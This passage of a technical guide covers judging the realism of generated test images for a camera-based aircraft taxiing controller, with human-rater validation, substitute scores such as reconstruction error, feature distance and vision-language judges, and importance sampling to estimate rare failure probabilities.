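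Finding the most probable image that could follow from the partly denoised one would require solving a more complicated equation, which takes too much computation for real images. The simpler equation is accurate only if the data are Gaussian, so Karczewski and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. At several noise levels, they compared its result with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image, none of which had a higher likelihood.

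What the densest images look like depends on the noise level at which the third step begins.

| Noise level at the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| High | A blank image |
| Moderate | A cartoon-like drawing |
| Low | A blurred image |

The cartoons are surprising because the training data, which included images of faces and churches, contained none. They had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, though the blurred images had the highest. Ordinary samplers never produce such images in practice.

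Karczewski and colleagues tested the effect of blur on 192 real photographs of faces, each at seven levels of blur, including none. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the likelihood had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by the size of its PNG file, with smaller files having higher likelihoods.

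The 97 per cent figure probably overstates how closely the two quantities are related among ordinary photographs. Most of the test images were blurred, some very heavily, so both quantities varied over an unusually wide range, which makes a high correlation more likely.

As with classifier guidance, tests on the latent code would miss the problem, because the sampler starts from an ordinary random code and the distortion enters during denoising.

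### Shrinking the noise of a diffusion model

Earlier researchers had noticed that shrinking a diffusion model's initial noise removes detail from the image but leaves the scene intact. To explain this, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, derived a condition under which shrinking a code also raises the density of its image. Let s be the direction in which the log density of the image rises fastest, and J the Jacobian of the generator. Shrinking the code z slightly moves the image in the direction −Jz, so the image becomes denser, or at least no less dense, if

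s · (−Jz) ≥ 0.

They call this score alignment. It always holds if the denoising equation is linear, but they construct a case where it fails, so it needs to be checked for each model. It held for 97 per cent of random codes in a model trained on CIFAR-10 and for all the codes they tested in EDM2, a much larger model trained on ImageNet. In these two models, shrinking a code a little usually raises both the density of the code and the density of the image.

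This doesn't justify ranking different failures by the density of their codes. The test compares a code with a slightly shorter version of itself, whereas unrelated images can differ in density because of what they depict. For example, EDM2 gives images of foxes and images of whistles clearly different likelihoods. The tested codes were also random draws, so the result covers only small steps inwards from the typical shell. Continuing inwards leads to the zero code, from which Bodin and colleagues got failed images.

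For EDM2, the correlation between density and PNG size reached 84 per cent. It was highest for density measured partway through denoising rather than in the finished image. Among ordinary samples, higher-density images were smoother and had less texture. Images of extremely low density were broken.

Karczewski and colleagues also provide a way to choose the density directly, which they call density guidance. The user picks a percentile q, and each denoising step multiplies the pull towards dense regions by

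1 + √(2D) · Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ∇log p‖².

D is the number of values in the noise, σ is the current noise level and ∇log p is the pull. For very noisy images the denominator is roughly D, so in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where D is 36,864, aiming for the 99th percentile strengthens each step by only about 1.7 per cent. Even changes this small alter the amount of visible detail, and a q below one half adds detail instead of removing it.

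### What to expect from each kind

| Generator | Effect of moving a code towards the origin | What to expect in the densest failures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | Usually cleaner and more average images; weak or oversaturated ones in some networks; no change if the network rescales its codes | Clean pictures that lack unusual conditions |
| Variational autoencoder | Possible blending of several training images | Faint or doubled features, or an untrained region |
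| Flow | Cleaner and less varied images after moderate shrinking in Glow; little evidence closer to the origin | Smooth, ordinary pictures |
| Diffusion model | Same scene with less detail; a failed image at zero | Missing texture and fine marks |

These are starting expectations, since networks of the same kind can behave differently. A tester can check a particular generator in a few minutes by multiplying each of 20 random codes by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0 and looking at the images.

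### When the failure comes from the blur

A density reward that smooths the image can cause failures that wouldn't happen on a real runway. If the search fades the painted dashes, for example, the taxiing controller may steer wrongly because the image lacks information that a real camera would record in the same conditions. Such a failure shows that the controller depends on the dashes, but not that it fails in the weather or light that the image seems to show.

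Smoothing can also hide real failures. A fresh skid mark or a line of tar might confuse the controller because it looks like a painted line. Such marks add detail, which tends to lower the image's density, so the density reward may push the search away from them.

A tester can find out whether lost detail explains a failure in three ways:

- Compress the failing image as a PNG and compare the file size with those of random images for the same aircraft position. An unusually small file suggests lost detail.
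- Restore the detail and run the controller again. With a diffusion model, the tester can keep the same initial noise and use density guidance with a lower percentile. With other generators, lengthening the code to √d may help, unless the network rescales it anyway.
- Blur real camera images that the controller normally handles well, by about the same amount. If it now fails on them too, blur alone may be the cause.

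A failure caused by blur can still matter, because real cameras lose detail in fog and when the lens is wet or out of focus. The tester has to judge whether the blur looks like the effect of one of these conditions. Fog hides the far end of the runway first, and water drops on the lens make separate patches blurry, but the smoothing from a density reward may not follow either pattern.

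## Checking the score against human judgement and choosing a substitute

Testers can check whether the latent density score works for their generator by comparing it with people's ratings of a few hundred images. The test has to use their own generator, controller and search, because the type of generator only roughly indicates how well the score will work.

### A test with human raters

These steps assume a code of 128 numbers, which has a typical length of 11.3.

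1. Draw 40 random codes and rescale each one to lengths of 6, 8, 10, 11.3 and 14. This gives 200 images in five bands of length, with the same 40 directions in every band.
2. Add 200 failures that the search found, each from a separate run, and 100 real camera images from similar positions.
3. Shuffle the images and hide their origins and scores from the raters.
4. Ask at least three people who know this camera's pictures two questions about each image. Could this camera have taken it? Does it match the aircraft's stated position?
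5. Measure how well the score separates the images that most raters called realistic from the others, first in the bands and then among the failures.

Step 5 is to pair every realistic image with every unrealistic one and find the share of pairs in which the realistic image has the higher score. This share, called the AUC, is 1 if the score separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

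The tester should also plot the share of realistic images in each band. If the images are unrealistic in both the lowest and highest bands, the density score can have an AUC near 0.5 even though the two-sided percentile separates realistic from unrealistic images well.

The raters' answers on the real images show whether they can do the task. Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked pairs of people whether generated images belonged to a given category in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The pairs agreed on 93 to 99 per cent of the handwritten digits, depending on the tool that made them, but on only 68 to 76 per cent of the small, blurry house numbers. Taxi images of 8 by 16 pixels would probably be harder still. If raters reject as many real runway images as generated ones, their answers can't validate any score.

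The question about position matters because the generator may draw the scene from the wrong place. If the latent code makes it draw the runway as seen from 3 metres left of the centre line when the aircraft is 3 metres to the right, a good controller will steer the wrong way. The generator has then caused the error, even if the picture is realistic.

### How many images to rate

Suppose raters call 40 of the 200 failures unrealistic, which is 20 per cent. The 95 per cent interval extends on either side by

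1.96 · √(0.2 · 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 14.5 and 25.5 per cent. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 failures.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If the 200 images came from 20 runs that each returned ten near-copies, the tester would have only about 20 independent failures, and the interval would extend about 17.5 percentage points either way.

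The AUC is less certain than the total number of images suggests, because its precision depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. With 40 unrealistic images and 160 realistic ones, a score unrelated to realism has an expected AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05, so an AUC below about 0.6 could be due to chance.

Even an AUC well above 0.6 doesn't justify discarding failures automatically. Suppose a cut-off removes 30 of the 40 unrealistic failures and 48 of the 160 realistic ones. The unrealistic share of the remaining failures falls from 20 to 8 per cent, but the tester loses 30 per cent of the realistic failures. It is safer to use the score to decide which failures people look at first.

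### Why random codes are not enough

A tester who skips the search and the bands, and instead correlates the score with ratings of a few hundred images from random codes, might reject a useful score. The scores of random 128-number codes have a standard deviation of only 8 nats. If the scores of found failures have a standard deviation of 30 nats and a correlation of 0.6 with realism, the same linear relation, with the same scatter, gives a correlation of only about 0.2 among random codes.

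The bands have the opposite problem because they deliberately spread the lengths widely. A high AUC for the bands shows that length affects realism in this generator, but only the AUC for the failures shows whether the score can sort the images the search returns.

Failures also differ from random images because the search selects them. Suppose 99 per cent of a generator's images are realistic, and the controller fails on 1 in 1,000 of those but on 1 in 5 of the unrealistic ones. Then unrealistic images account for two thirds of failures, even when the tester draws codes at random. A search can increase that share by moving towards the artefacts most likely to make the controller fail.

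*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) addresses the reverse problem of finding codes that make a text-to-image model produce a bad picture. It used image classifiers to check whether the requested object was there. An ordinary gradient search on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time according to the classifiers, but only 12.5 per cent according to human annotators. Most of the apparent successes were therefore classifier errors, not bad pictures.

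They then added a classifier trained only on object outlines, which made the group of classifiers harder to fool. In a comparison of 40 searches, the share that people confirmed as the generator's fault rose from 32.5 to 77.5 per cent. Similarly, as a controller gets harder to fool, a larger share of the remaining failures is likely to come from the generator, so the tester should repeat the ratings after each major improvement to the controller.

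### What people made of generated test images

Riccio and Tonella's study is a useful model for designing such tests. They collected images that five tools had generated to make image classifiers fail, and recruited 220 people on a crowdsourcing site to judge them. Two people looked at each image and said what it showed or that it didn't belong to the domain. The study admitted only workers with approval rates above 95 per cent and discarded answers from anyone who failed an easy check question.

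They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the domain. They point out that validity differs from realism, because a digitally altered dog may be easy to recognise and still look extremely unrealistic. Their validity rates are therefore probably higher than realism rates would be.

Sinvad, the tool most like a latent-code search, found 20 misclassified images in the ImageNet task by changing BigGAN's codes. Two assessors disagreed on whether ten of the images were valid, and judged six of the other ten valid. The reported validity rate of 60 per cent leaves out the disputed images. It would be 30 per cent if they were all counted as invalid and 80 per cent if they were all counted as valid. Testers should report disputed images instead of dropping them, since they may be the ones with subtle artefacts.

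Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same latent-code search on three kinds of generator and had 364 people assess the resulting images in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. The search started from codes that gave correctly classified images, then mixed and mutated those codes until the classifier failed. The table gives the share of failures that both of an image's assessors called valid when the search used the larger of two starting step sizes.

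| Images | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 40% |
| House numbers | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% |
| Teddy bears | 100% (of 14) | 84% | 94% |
| Pizzas | 80% (of 25) | 87% | 100% |

These percentages count disputed images as not valid, so they aren't directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's. The same diffusion model, fine-tuned on different images, produced valid failures 23 per cent of the time in one task and 100 per cent in another. A validity rate from one set of images is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another.

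To prevent unrealistic images, Maryam and colleagues kept every number in a code within the range that the generator normally receives. This only weakly limits the code's length. In a large sample of 128-number Gaussian codes, the most extreme values are beyond 4, so a code with every number at 4 would pass, even though it is four times the typical length.

They also found that larger search steps didn't always reduce validity. For teddy bears, the larger starting step produced a higher share of valid images with all three generators, while for CIFAR-10 it produced a lower share with two of them. So how far a search moves doesn't reliably show whether its images are still valid.

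In Riccio and Tonella's study, people judged 90 per cent of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Where the digit had changed, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) made a similar check for driving by asking people whether two images showed the same road shape and direction of turn. An automatic check of the same property wrongly passed only 3 per cent of the altered images, but it also discarded 18 per cent of valid ones. The study's separate realism survey included 18 simulator images and 18 real ones for comparison.

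People need to see video to judge failures that unfold over several seconds. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) showed 12 videos of simulated driving failures to 30 experienced drivers, who rated the other vehicles' movements on a five-point scale and gave a reason for any rating below neutral. The reasons help a tester see which fault in the generator to fix. But because the drivers were asked about movement, their ratings can't replace ratings of the images.

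### Bad images from ordinary codes

A better test of the code would not be enough to rule out unrealistic images, because Liu and colleagues found distorted images at codes that passed their checks for Gaussian noise. Their method found a human-confirmed failure in 80.7 per cent of searches with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and only 12.7 per cent of its successful codes failed the checks.

The checks were lenient. They relied on the Shapiro–Wilk test, which missed several kinds of faulty code in Bodin and colleagues' comparison. They also allowed a variance of up to 1.05, which is nearly seven standard deviations above the average for a code of 36,864 numbers. Some codes that passed may therefore have been unusual.

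But Liu and colleagues also produced such distorted images from randomly drawn codes, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the checks. They found that the bad codes form connected regions in which every code they sampled gave a similar distortion. For five object categories their search had identified as fragile, 9.2 per cent of random images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5 per cent from the older model GLIDE didn't show the requested object. No score based on the length of the code can detect these images, so any substitute has to use the image itself or what the generator learned from its training data.

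### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on real images usually reproduces similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unrealistic image. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies this idea to a latent code z. It decodes the code, passes the result through the autoencoder once more and measures the difference:

error(z) = ‖dec(z) − dec(enc(dec(z)))‖.

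Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators that use reconstruction, and reported an average agreement of 78 per cent with people. This figure overstates how well the validators work, because most of the images were valid. Their counts add up to 95 images that people called invalid. SelfOracle, the more accurate validator, rejected 29 of these, all from one tool, and it rejected almost all of that tool's house-number images. It accepted all 65 invalid images from the other tools and tasks.

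On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoders had learned so many small-scale features that they could rebuild almost anything. The validators also rejected simple black-and-white pictures of house numbers that people could read, because the training images were in colour.

A search can easily lower this reconstruction error. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals* deliberately lowers it by following its gradient, to make the examples more plausible. If a tester's search did the same, it would probably move towards smooth, plain images, which are easy to reconstruct. An autoencoder that is also the generator is especially unsuitable for scoring plausibility, since it may reproduce its own artefacts perfectly.

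Reconstruction error is more useful in combination with other measures. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combined it with 12 other ways of comparing an altered image with its original. One of their datasets contained photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial snow, rain and fog. Their method works like this:

1. People label some pairs of original and altered images as valid or invalid.
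2. A simple classifier learns to predict the labels from the 13 measures.
3. It labels the remaining pairs wherever its confidence is above a threshold.
4. People label a batch of the pairs it was unsure about, and it retrains on all the labels so far. The last two steps repeat until every pair has a label.

The method reached 97 per cent accuracy on average. Using all the measures raised accuracy by 15 per cent compared with reconstruction error alone, and asking people repeated questions added another 7.5 per cent. In a failure search, the original could be the image generated from the starting latent code. The classifier may still misclassify a new kind of artefact with high confidence, so people should also check a random sample of the failures it accepts.

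### Discriminator output

An adversarial network comes with a ready-made judge, the discriminator. If it has trained perfectly on equal numbers of real and generated images, its output for an image x is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)),

so D/(1 − D) is the ratio of the two densities. This is the kind of ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend. But the better the generator becomes, the closer the ratio gets to 1 for every image, and the less it can tell the tester.

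A real discriminator is also unreliable on found failures. It was trained on images from random codes, which may not have included the artefacts that a search produces. Liu and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this, although their classifiers were built to recognise objects, not to rate realism. A search with access to the classifiers' gradients caused classification errors far more often than it spoiled the image.

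A classifier trained on people's ratings estimates more directly whether people would find an image realistic. *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019) computed several scores from the layers of a pretrained network and fitted them to human ratings of single images. A tester could do the same with the rated failures, but 40 unrealistic examples are very few to learn from, and a search that optimised the classifier's score could fool it as easily as any other classifier.

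### Density and distance in a feature space

Networks trained on large image collections turn each image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, which reflect its content better than raw pixels do. A tester can fit a Gaussian to the features of real camera images and compute the density of the failing image's features under it.

The score depends heavily on which network supplies the features. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, scored 10,000 generated pictures of wild animals in this way. Many of the lowest-scoring images looked like anomalies when the features came from CLIP, which learned to match pictures to captions, but most looked fine when the features came from Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers judged these examples by eye, but a statistical test also showed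 that the CLIP features were closer to Gaussian than the Inception features.

Other work compares the features with people's ability to tell real images from generated ones. According to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), the scores that agree best with people mostly use features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, while scores based on another such network, SimCLRv2, show almost no relation to human judgement. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports that, on CIFAR-10, people misjudged whether an image was real or generated 9 per cent of the time for the flow model ResFlow and 39 per cent of the time for BigGAN. These comparisons rank whole generators, so a score that does well in them may still be poor at picking out the bad images from a single generator.

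Feature density can have the same problem as latent prior density, because a search that favours high values would move towards the centre of the Gaussian, where there are practically no real images. The tester should therefore compare each failure's distance from the centre with the distances of real images that weren't used to fit the Gaussian, and count the failure as unusual if its distance is either much smaller or much larger than theirs.

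The realism score compares an image with individual real images instead. Each real image gets a sphere whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour in feature space. The score of a generated image g is

R(g) = max over real images r of radius(r) / distance(g, r),

so it is at least 1 if the image lies inside any of the spheres. The tester can also look at the nearest real image, which makes a poor score easier to understand. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) records this nearest image for every generated picture.

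Both measures work badly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, ranked generated tissue samples and anime portraits by realism score and could see no difference between the top and bottom images. Similarity to real images may also reflect subject more than quality. In one comparison in *VIEScore* (2023), DINO feature similarity correlated at 0.65 with people's ratings of whether the picture showed the right thing, but at −0.02 with their ratings of its visual quality.

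If the score is the distance to real images, a search can improve it by copying one of those images or by moving the failure towards common conditions. Failures in rare conditions score poorly however realistic they look, because few real images are close to them. The tester can check for this by, for example, removing all the dusk images from the reference set and then scoring them. If these real photographs score as badly as the failures, the score can't distinguish rare images from unrealistic ones.

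### Density of the encoded training data

Instead of asking whether a code is dense under the prior, Xu and colleagues ask whether the codes of many training images are close to it. They also call their measure a latent density score, although it is different from the one this far. For n training codes zᵢ and a chosen width σ, it is

D(z) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The measure is based on the idea that a generator does best in regions where it had plenty of training data. It takes less than 10 milliseconds to compute, compared with 29 seconds to generate an image with the diffusion model. In the examples shown, the top-scoring images are clear and the lowest-scoring ones are often distorted. In a user study, 11 of 12 people preferred the high-scoring set of images, but they compared only two sets of nine, so the study shows little about how well the measure ranks single images.

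The measure may also add less information than it seems to. If the training codes follow the standard Gaussian exactly, the average of D(z) is a constant times exp(−‖z‖² / 2(1 + σ²)), which depends only on the code's length ‖z‖, so it ranks codes exactly as the prior density does. The measure adds information only where the training codes depart from the prior, and a large σ blurs those departures. Xu and colleagues used σ = 20, which is larger than the typical distance of 16 between two random codes of 128 numbers.

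The StyleGAN results differ because they use the model's intermediate codes, which need not be Gaussian. StyleGAN produced these codes from random vectors rather than from training images.

A search that rewards high scores on this measure moves towards the region where training codes are densest. Xu and colleagues warn that this favours common cases over rare ones. Among the tissue images, those with low scores were mostly blank but not of poor quality. A smaller σ reduces the bias because it lets codes in small clusters score well too.

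### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can answer almost the same question as a human rater without training on the tester's images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used three such models to judge driving photographs with fog, rain, snow or darkness added by software. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

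Ruck and colleagues also showed the models real photographs of the same conditions, and the models didn't accept all of them. In most conditions, the models accepted images from the best editing software at least as often as real photographs. But they saw each edited image beside its original and each real photograph alone, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable and don't show that the edited images were more realistic. Ruck and colleagues have not yet compared the models' verdicts with people's.

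*ImagenWorld* (2026) made that comparison for a range of image-generation tasks. A vision-language model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.57 to 0.70, about as well as one person's ratings correlated with another's. For visual artefacts, though, the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, and it was too lenient about the flaws a tester most needs to catch, such as glitches at the edges of objects.

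A vision-language model that judges photographs well may do worse on generated images. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) had several models describe 50 photographs and 50 synthetic street scenes, and every model's descriptions matched people's less closely on the synthetic scenes. Seo and colleagues also found that a search can raise such a model's score without any meaningful change in the video.

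### Choosing a substitute

Once people have rated the 200 failures, a tester can try every substitute on the same images with little extra work. The score with the highest AUC of the seven will look better than it is, because its lead is partly due to chance. The tester should therefore choose a substitute using half of the failures and measure its AUC on the other half.

The distance to real camera images, measured in features that suit those images, is a sensible first candidate because the tester can check a surprising result by looking at the nearest photograph. A vision-language judge is a good second candidate because it is likely to make different mistakes. The tester must keep the chosen score out of the search, or the search will optimize for it.

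A substitute is often unnecessary, because at 10 seconds per image, three people can each rate 200 failures in a little over half an hour. An automatic score is useful when a search returns tens of thousands of failures, but people should still rate every failure that leads to a change in the controller or appears in a safety report.

### Three separate columns in the report

A report on the failures should give the length percentile, the realism rating and the estimated frequency in separate columns. Here is an invented example for the taxiing controller:

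| Failure | Length percentile | Raters who called it realistic | Estimated frequency under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded dashes | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ (too short) | 3 of 10 | Not estimated |
| Skid mark near the centre line | 0.87 | 9 of 10 | 2 in 100,000 runs |
| Doubled centre line | 0.64 | 0 of 10 | 4 in 1,000 runs |

A tester could not tell from a single plausibility score how to handle each failure. The faded dashes probably come from a search that rewarded density, so the tester should restore the detail and run the controller again. The skid mark is rare but still needs an engineer's attention. The doubled line is the most frequent failure and has an ordinary latent code, but it comes from a fault in the generator. The tester has to fix that fault before relying on any total failure rate.

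The frequency column has to describe a group of similar failures, such as all those with skid marks near the centre line, because the chance of drawing one exact code is zero. If nobody has estimated the frequency, the entry should be "not estimated", since neither a high density nor a unanimous realism rating can substitute for an estimate.

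## Estimating failure probability by importance sampling over latent codes

To fill in the frequency column, a tester has to estimate a failure probability, which is the share of the prior's probability that belongs to failing codes. Let I(z) be 1 if the run fails with code z and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

P = ∫ I(z) p(z) dz.

For a run of many frames, z lists the codes of all the frames in order. It must also include anything else that varies at random, such as the aircraft's starting position or fresh noise during denoising. To get the frequency of one kind of failure, such as those with skid marks near the centre line, the tester sets I(z) to 1 only for failures of that kind.

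The formula has no Jacobian term because the generator can stretch a region of codes without changing the region's probability. The prior density is therefore the right quantity for this calculation, even for a generator where it doesn't indicate how realistic an image is.

### Plain sampling needs about 100 failures

The simplest method is to draw N codes from the prior, run the simulation with each, and report the share that fail. Over many repetitions, the average of this estimate is exactly P. Its relative standard error is

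√((1 − P) / (N P)).

For rare failures, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so a 10 per cent error takes about 100 failures. In the earlier threshold-4 example, a run fails when one component *a* of a 128-number code exceeds 4, which has a probability of 3.17 in 100,000. Collecting 100 failures takes about 3.2 million runs, or more than five weeks at one second per run.

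Researchers sometimes do this much simulation to get a reliable reference value. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* used a computer cluster for three weeks to simulate a car at a crossing. In the scenario where collisions were rarest, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions. The hardest case in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) was a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about 5.6 times in 10 million. Two billion runs took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Neither simulator has to generate camera images, which would make every run slower.

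### Sampling from a proposal and correcting with weights

Importance sampling draws codes from a proposal q that produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral leaves its value unchanged:

P = ∫ I(z) · (p(z) / q(z)) · q(z) dz.

This is now an average over codes from q, so the tester can estimate it from N such codes as

P̂ = (1/N) Σ I(zᵢ) w(zᵢ), where w(z) = p(z) / q(z).

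The estimate is still right on average, provided that q can produce every failing code that the prior can. The log weight, log w(z), is the latent density score minus log q(z). A program should subtract these logarithms before exponentiating, because when the latent space has many dimensions, the densities are too small for a computer to store.

The variance of the estimate is (M − P²)/N, where M is the second moment of the weighted failures:

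M = ∫ I(z) p(z)² / q(z) dz.

Reaching a 10 per cent error therefore takes 100 · (M/P² − 1) runs. With a bad proposal q, importance sampling can need more runs than plain sampling, because M is large when failing codes that are common under the prior are very rare under q.

The ideal proposal is the prior restricted to failures, q*(z) = I(z) p(z) / P. Under q*, every weight equals P, so a single run would give P exactly, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Nobody can use q* directly because its formula contains the unknown P, but a tester can try to approximate it. A draw from q* is a typical failure, so a good proposal has to imitate typical failures, including all the ordinary variation unrelated to the fault.

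### From 3.2 million runs to 450

In the threshold-4 example, a simple proposal adds 4 to the component in the failing direction and leaves the other 127 directions as they are under the prior. Those 127 directions then cancel out of the weight, which becomes

w = e^(8 − 4a).

About half of the runs now fail. A failure just past the threshold has a weight of about 1/3,000, and failures further out have smaller weights. The second moment of the weighted result of one run is e¹⁶ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or about 5.5 P². Reaching a relative standard error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 450 runs, or less than eight minutes at one second per run.

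M depends mainly on the 127 directions that don't affect the failure. If the proposal gives each of them a variance of v instead of 1, with v greater than one half, each direction multiplies M by v/√(2v − 1). This factor is close to 1, but M is multiplied by it 127 times.

| Variance in the other 127 directions | Factor on the second moment | Runs for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,800 | 980,000 |
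| 1.2 | 6 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1,100 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 33,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.5 or less | Infinite | No number is enough |

A proposal that is too wide wastes runs, but one that is too narrow can ruin the estimate. Along a coordinate x where the proposal has variance v, p² falls like e^(−x²) and 1/q grows like e^(x²/2v). If v is one half or less, 1/q grows at least as fast as p² falls, so the integral of p²/q diverges.

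The estimate is still right on average in that case, but only because extremely rare codes with enormous weights raise the average. At v = 0.5, a failing code typically gets a weight about 200,000 times smaller than it would at v = 1. A batch of a few thousand runs will almost always give a failure probability that is far too low.

Runs with many frames are even more sensitive to the variance. With 20 frames of 128 numbers each, a variance of 0.95 multiplies the second moment by about 35.

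### Why a fit around the densest failure goes wrong

If a tester fits the proposal to failures from a search that rewards density, the proposal's variance shrinks in the irrelevant directions. The search shortens the codes in those directions, and the fitted variance falls with the square of their length. Shortening them by 11 per cent gives a variance of about 0.8, and shortening them by 30 per cent gives 0.49, which makes the second moment infinite. At the densest failure, all 127 irrelevant components are zero, so a tight cluster of codes around it gives a variance near zero.

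The failure with the highest prior density is still a good centre for a proposal distribution. The proposal that needs 450 runs is centred there, at coordinate 4 in the failing direction and 0 in all others. It works because its spread comes from the prior rather than the search.

Fitting a full covariance matrix, which holds the variance in every direction and the correlations between directions, can go wrong even when the failures are typical. For the threshold-4 controller, the true variance of the failures is 1 in each of the 127 irrelevant directions. By a standard result on random matrices, the variance fitted to 1,000 typical failures ranges by chance from about 0.41 in some directions to 1.84 in others. The lowest value is below one half, so the second moment is infinite. Raising the lowest fitted variance above one half takes about 1,500 failures, and getting an efficient proposal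 takes many more.

One protection is to draw some of the codes from the prior, for example with q = 0.9 q_fit + 0.1 p. No weight can then exceed 10, so the tester never needs more than ten times as many runs as plain sampling. If q_fit is good, this adds few runs. In the threshold-4 example, the number needed rises from 450 to at most about 510. But a batch of 10,000 runs contains only about 1,000 codes from the prior, and probably none of those fail. If q_fit is too narrow, the estimate will therefore usually still be too low.

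### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in stages and doesn't need any failures to start from. It needs a margin for each run that reaches zero when the run fails, such as the miss distance in adaptive stress testing. For the taxiing aircraft, the margin could be 10 metres minus the largest distance from the centre line. The tester also picks a family of distributions to search, such as Gaussians with an adjustable mean, and starts from the prior.

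1. Draw a batch of codes from the current proposal and run the simulation with each one.
2. Set a temporary threshold that a fixed share of the runs, say a tenth, has passed. If more than that share has failed outright, use real failure as the threshold.
3. Give each run past the threshold its importance weight p/q.
4. Fit the family to these weighted codes by maximum likelihood, which gives the next proposal.
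5. Repeat until the threshold is real failure. Then draw a fresh batch from the last proposal and compute P̂ from it.

The name comes from step 4. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, derive it by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, from the ideal proposal q* to q. Only one term of the divergence depends on q, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log q(z) over typical failures. If q is Gaussian, the solution has the same mean and covariance as the failures.

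With very large batches and an adjustable mean, the method solves the threshold-4 example in three steps. The threshold rises from 1.28 to 3.04 and then to 4, while the mean in the failing direction moves from 0 to 1.76, 3.32 and finally 4.23. The final proposal needs about 450 runs for a 10 per cent error, similar to the number needed with the proposal built by hand.

With real batches, the mean also moves by chance in the other 127 directions. A mean estimated from 100 equally weighted failures is off by about 0.1 in each direction, and together these errors multiply the second moment by about e^(127/100), or 3.6. For the driving model with 921,600 noise values, even 10,000 failures would still multiply it by about 10⁴⁰. Learning a shift in every direction is therefore hopeless in such a large space, even if the tester leaves the variances alone.

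*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes an improved version that uses every run. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth factor, multiplying each weight by Φ(−g/σ), where g is the margin, Φ is the normal distribution function and σ sets how gradual the transition is. Runs closer to failure therefore count for more. After each batch, the method lowers σ as far as it can without making the weights too uneven. It stops when the smooth factor approximates the true failure indicator well enough.

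Both versions depend on the margin. If the controller fails suddenly when it mistakes a tar line for a painted one, the runs just before that point may have good margins. The margins then don't guide the batches towards this failure, and the batches may move towards some other, more gradual one.

### Subset simulation and sequential importance sampling

Subset simulation also uses intermediate thresholds, but it avoids importance weights. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones: the chance of passing the first threshold, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on. For the threshold-4 example, with a tenth of the codes passing each temporary threshold, the thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and finally 4. The probability is

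0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

The first factor comes from plain sampling. For the others, the tester needs random codes from beyond the previous threshold, and gets them by changing the codes that have already passed it:

1. Take a code z that is past the threshold.
2. Draw a fresh random code ξ and form z′ = √(1 − s²) · z + s · ξ, where s is a step size between 0 and 1.
3. Run the simulation with z′. If the run is also past the threshold, continue from z′. Otherwise, count z again and continue from it.

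The square root keeps the new code at its proper length, for the same reason as in Bodin and colleagues' correction for averages. A typical code therefore stays typical, however many irrelevant directions there are. This is a big advantage over a fitted Gaussian, whose errors add up with every extra direction.

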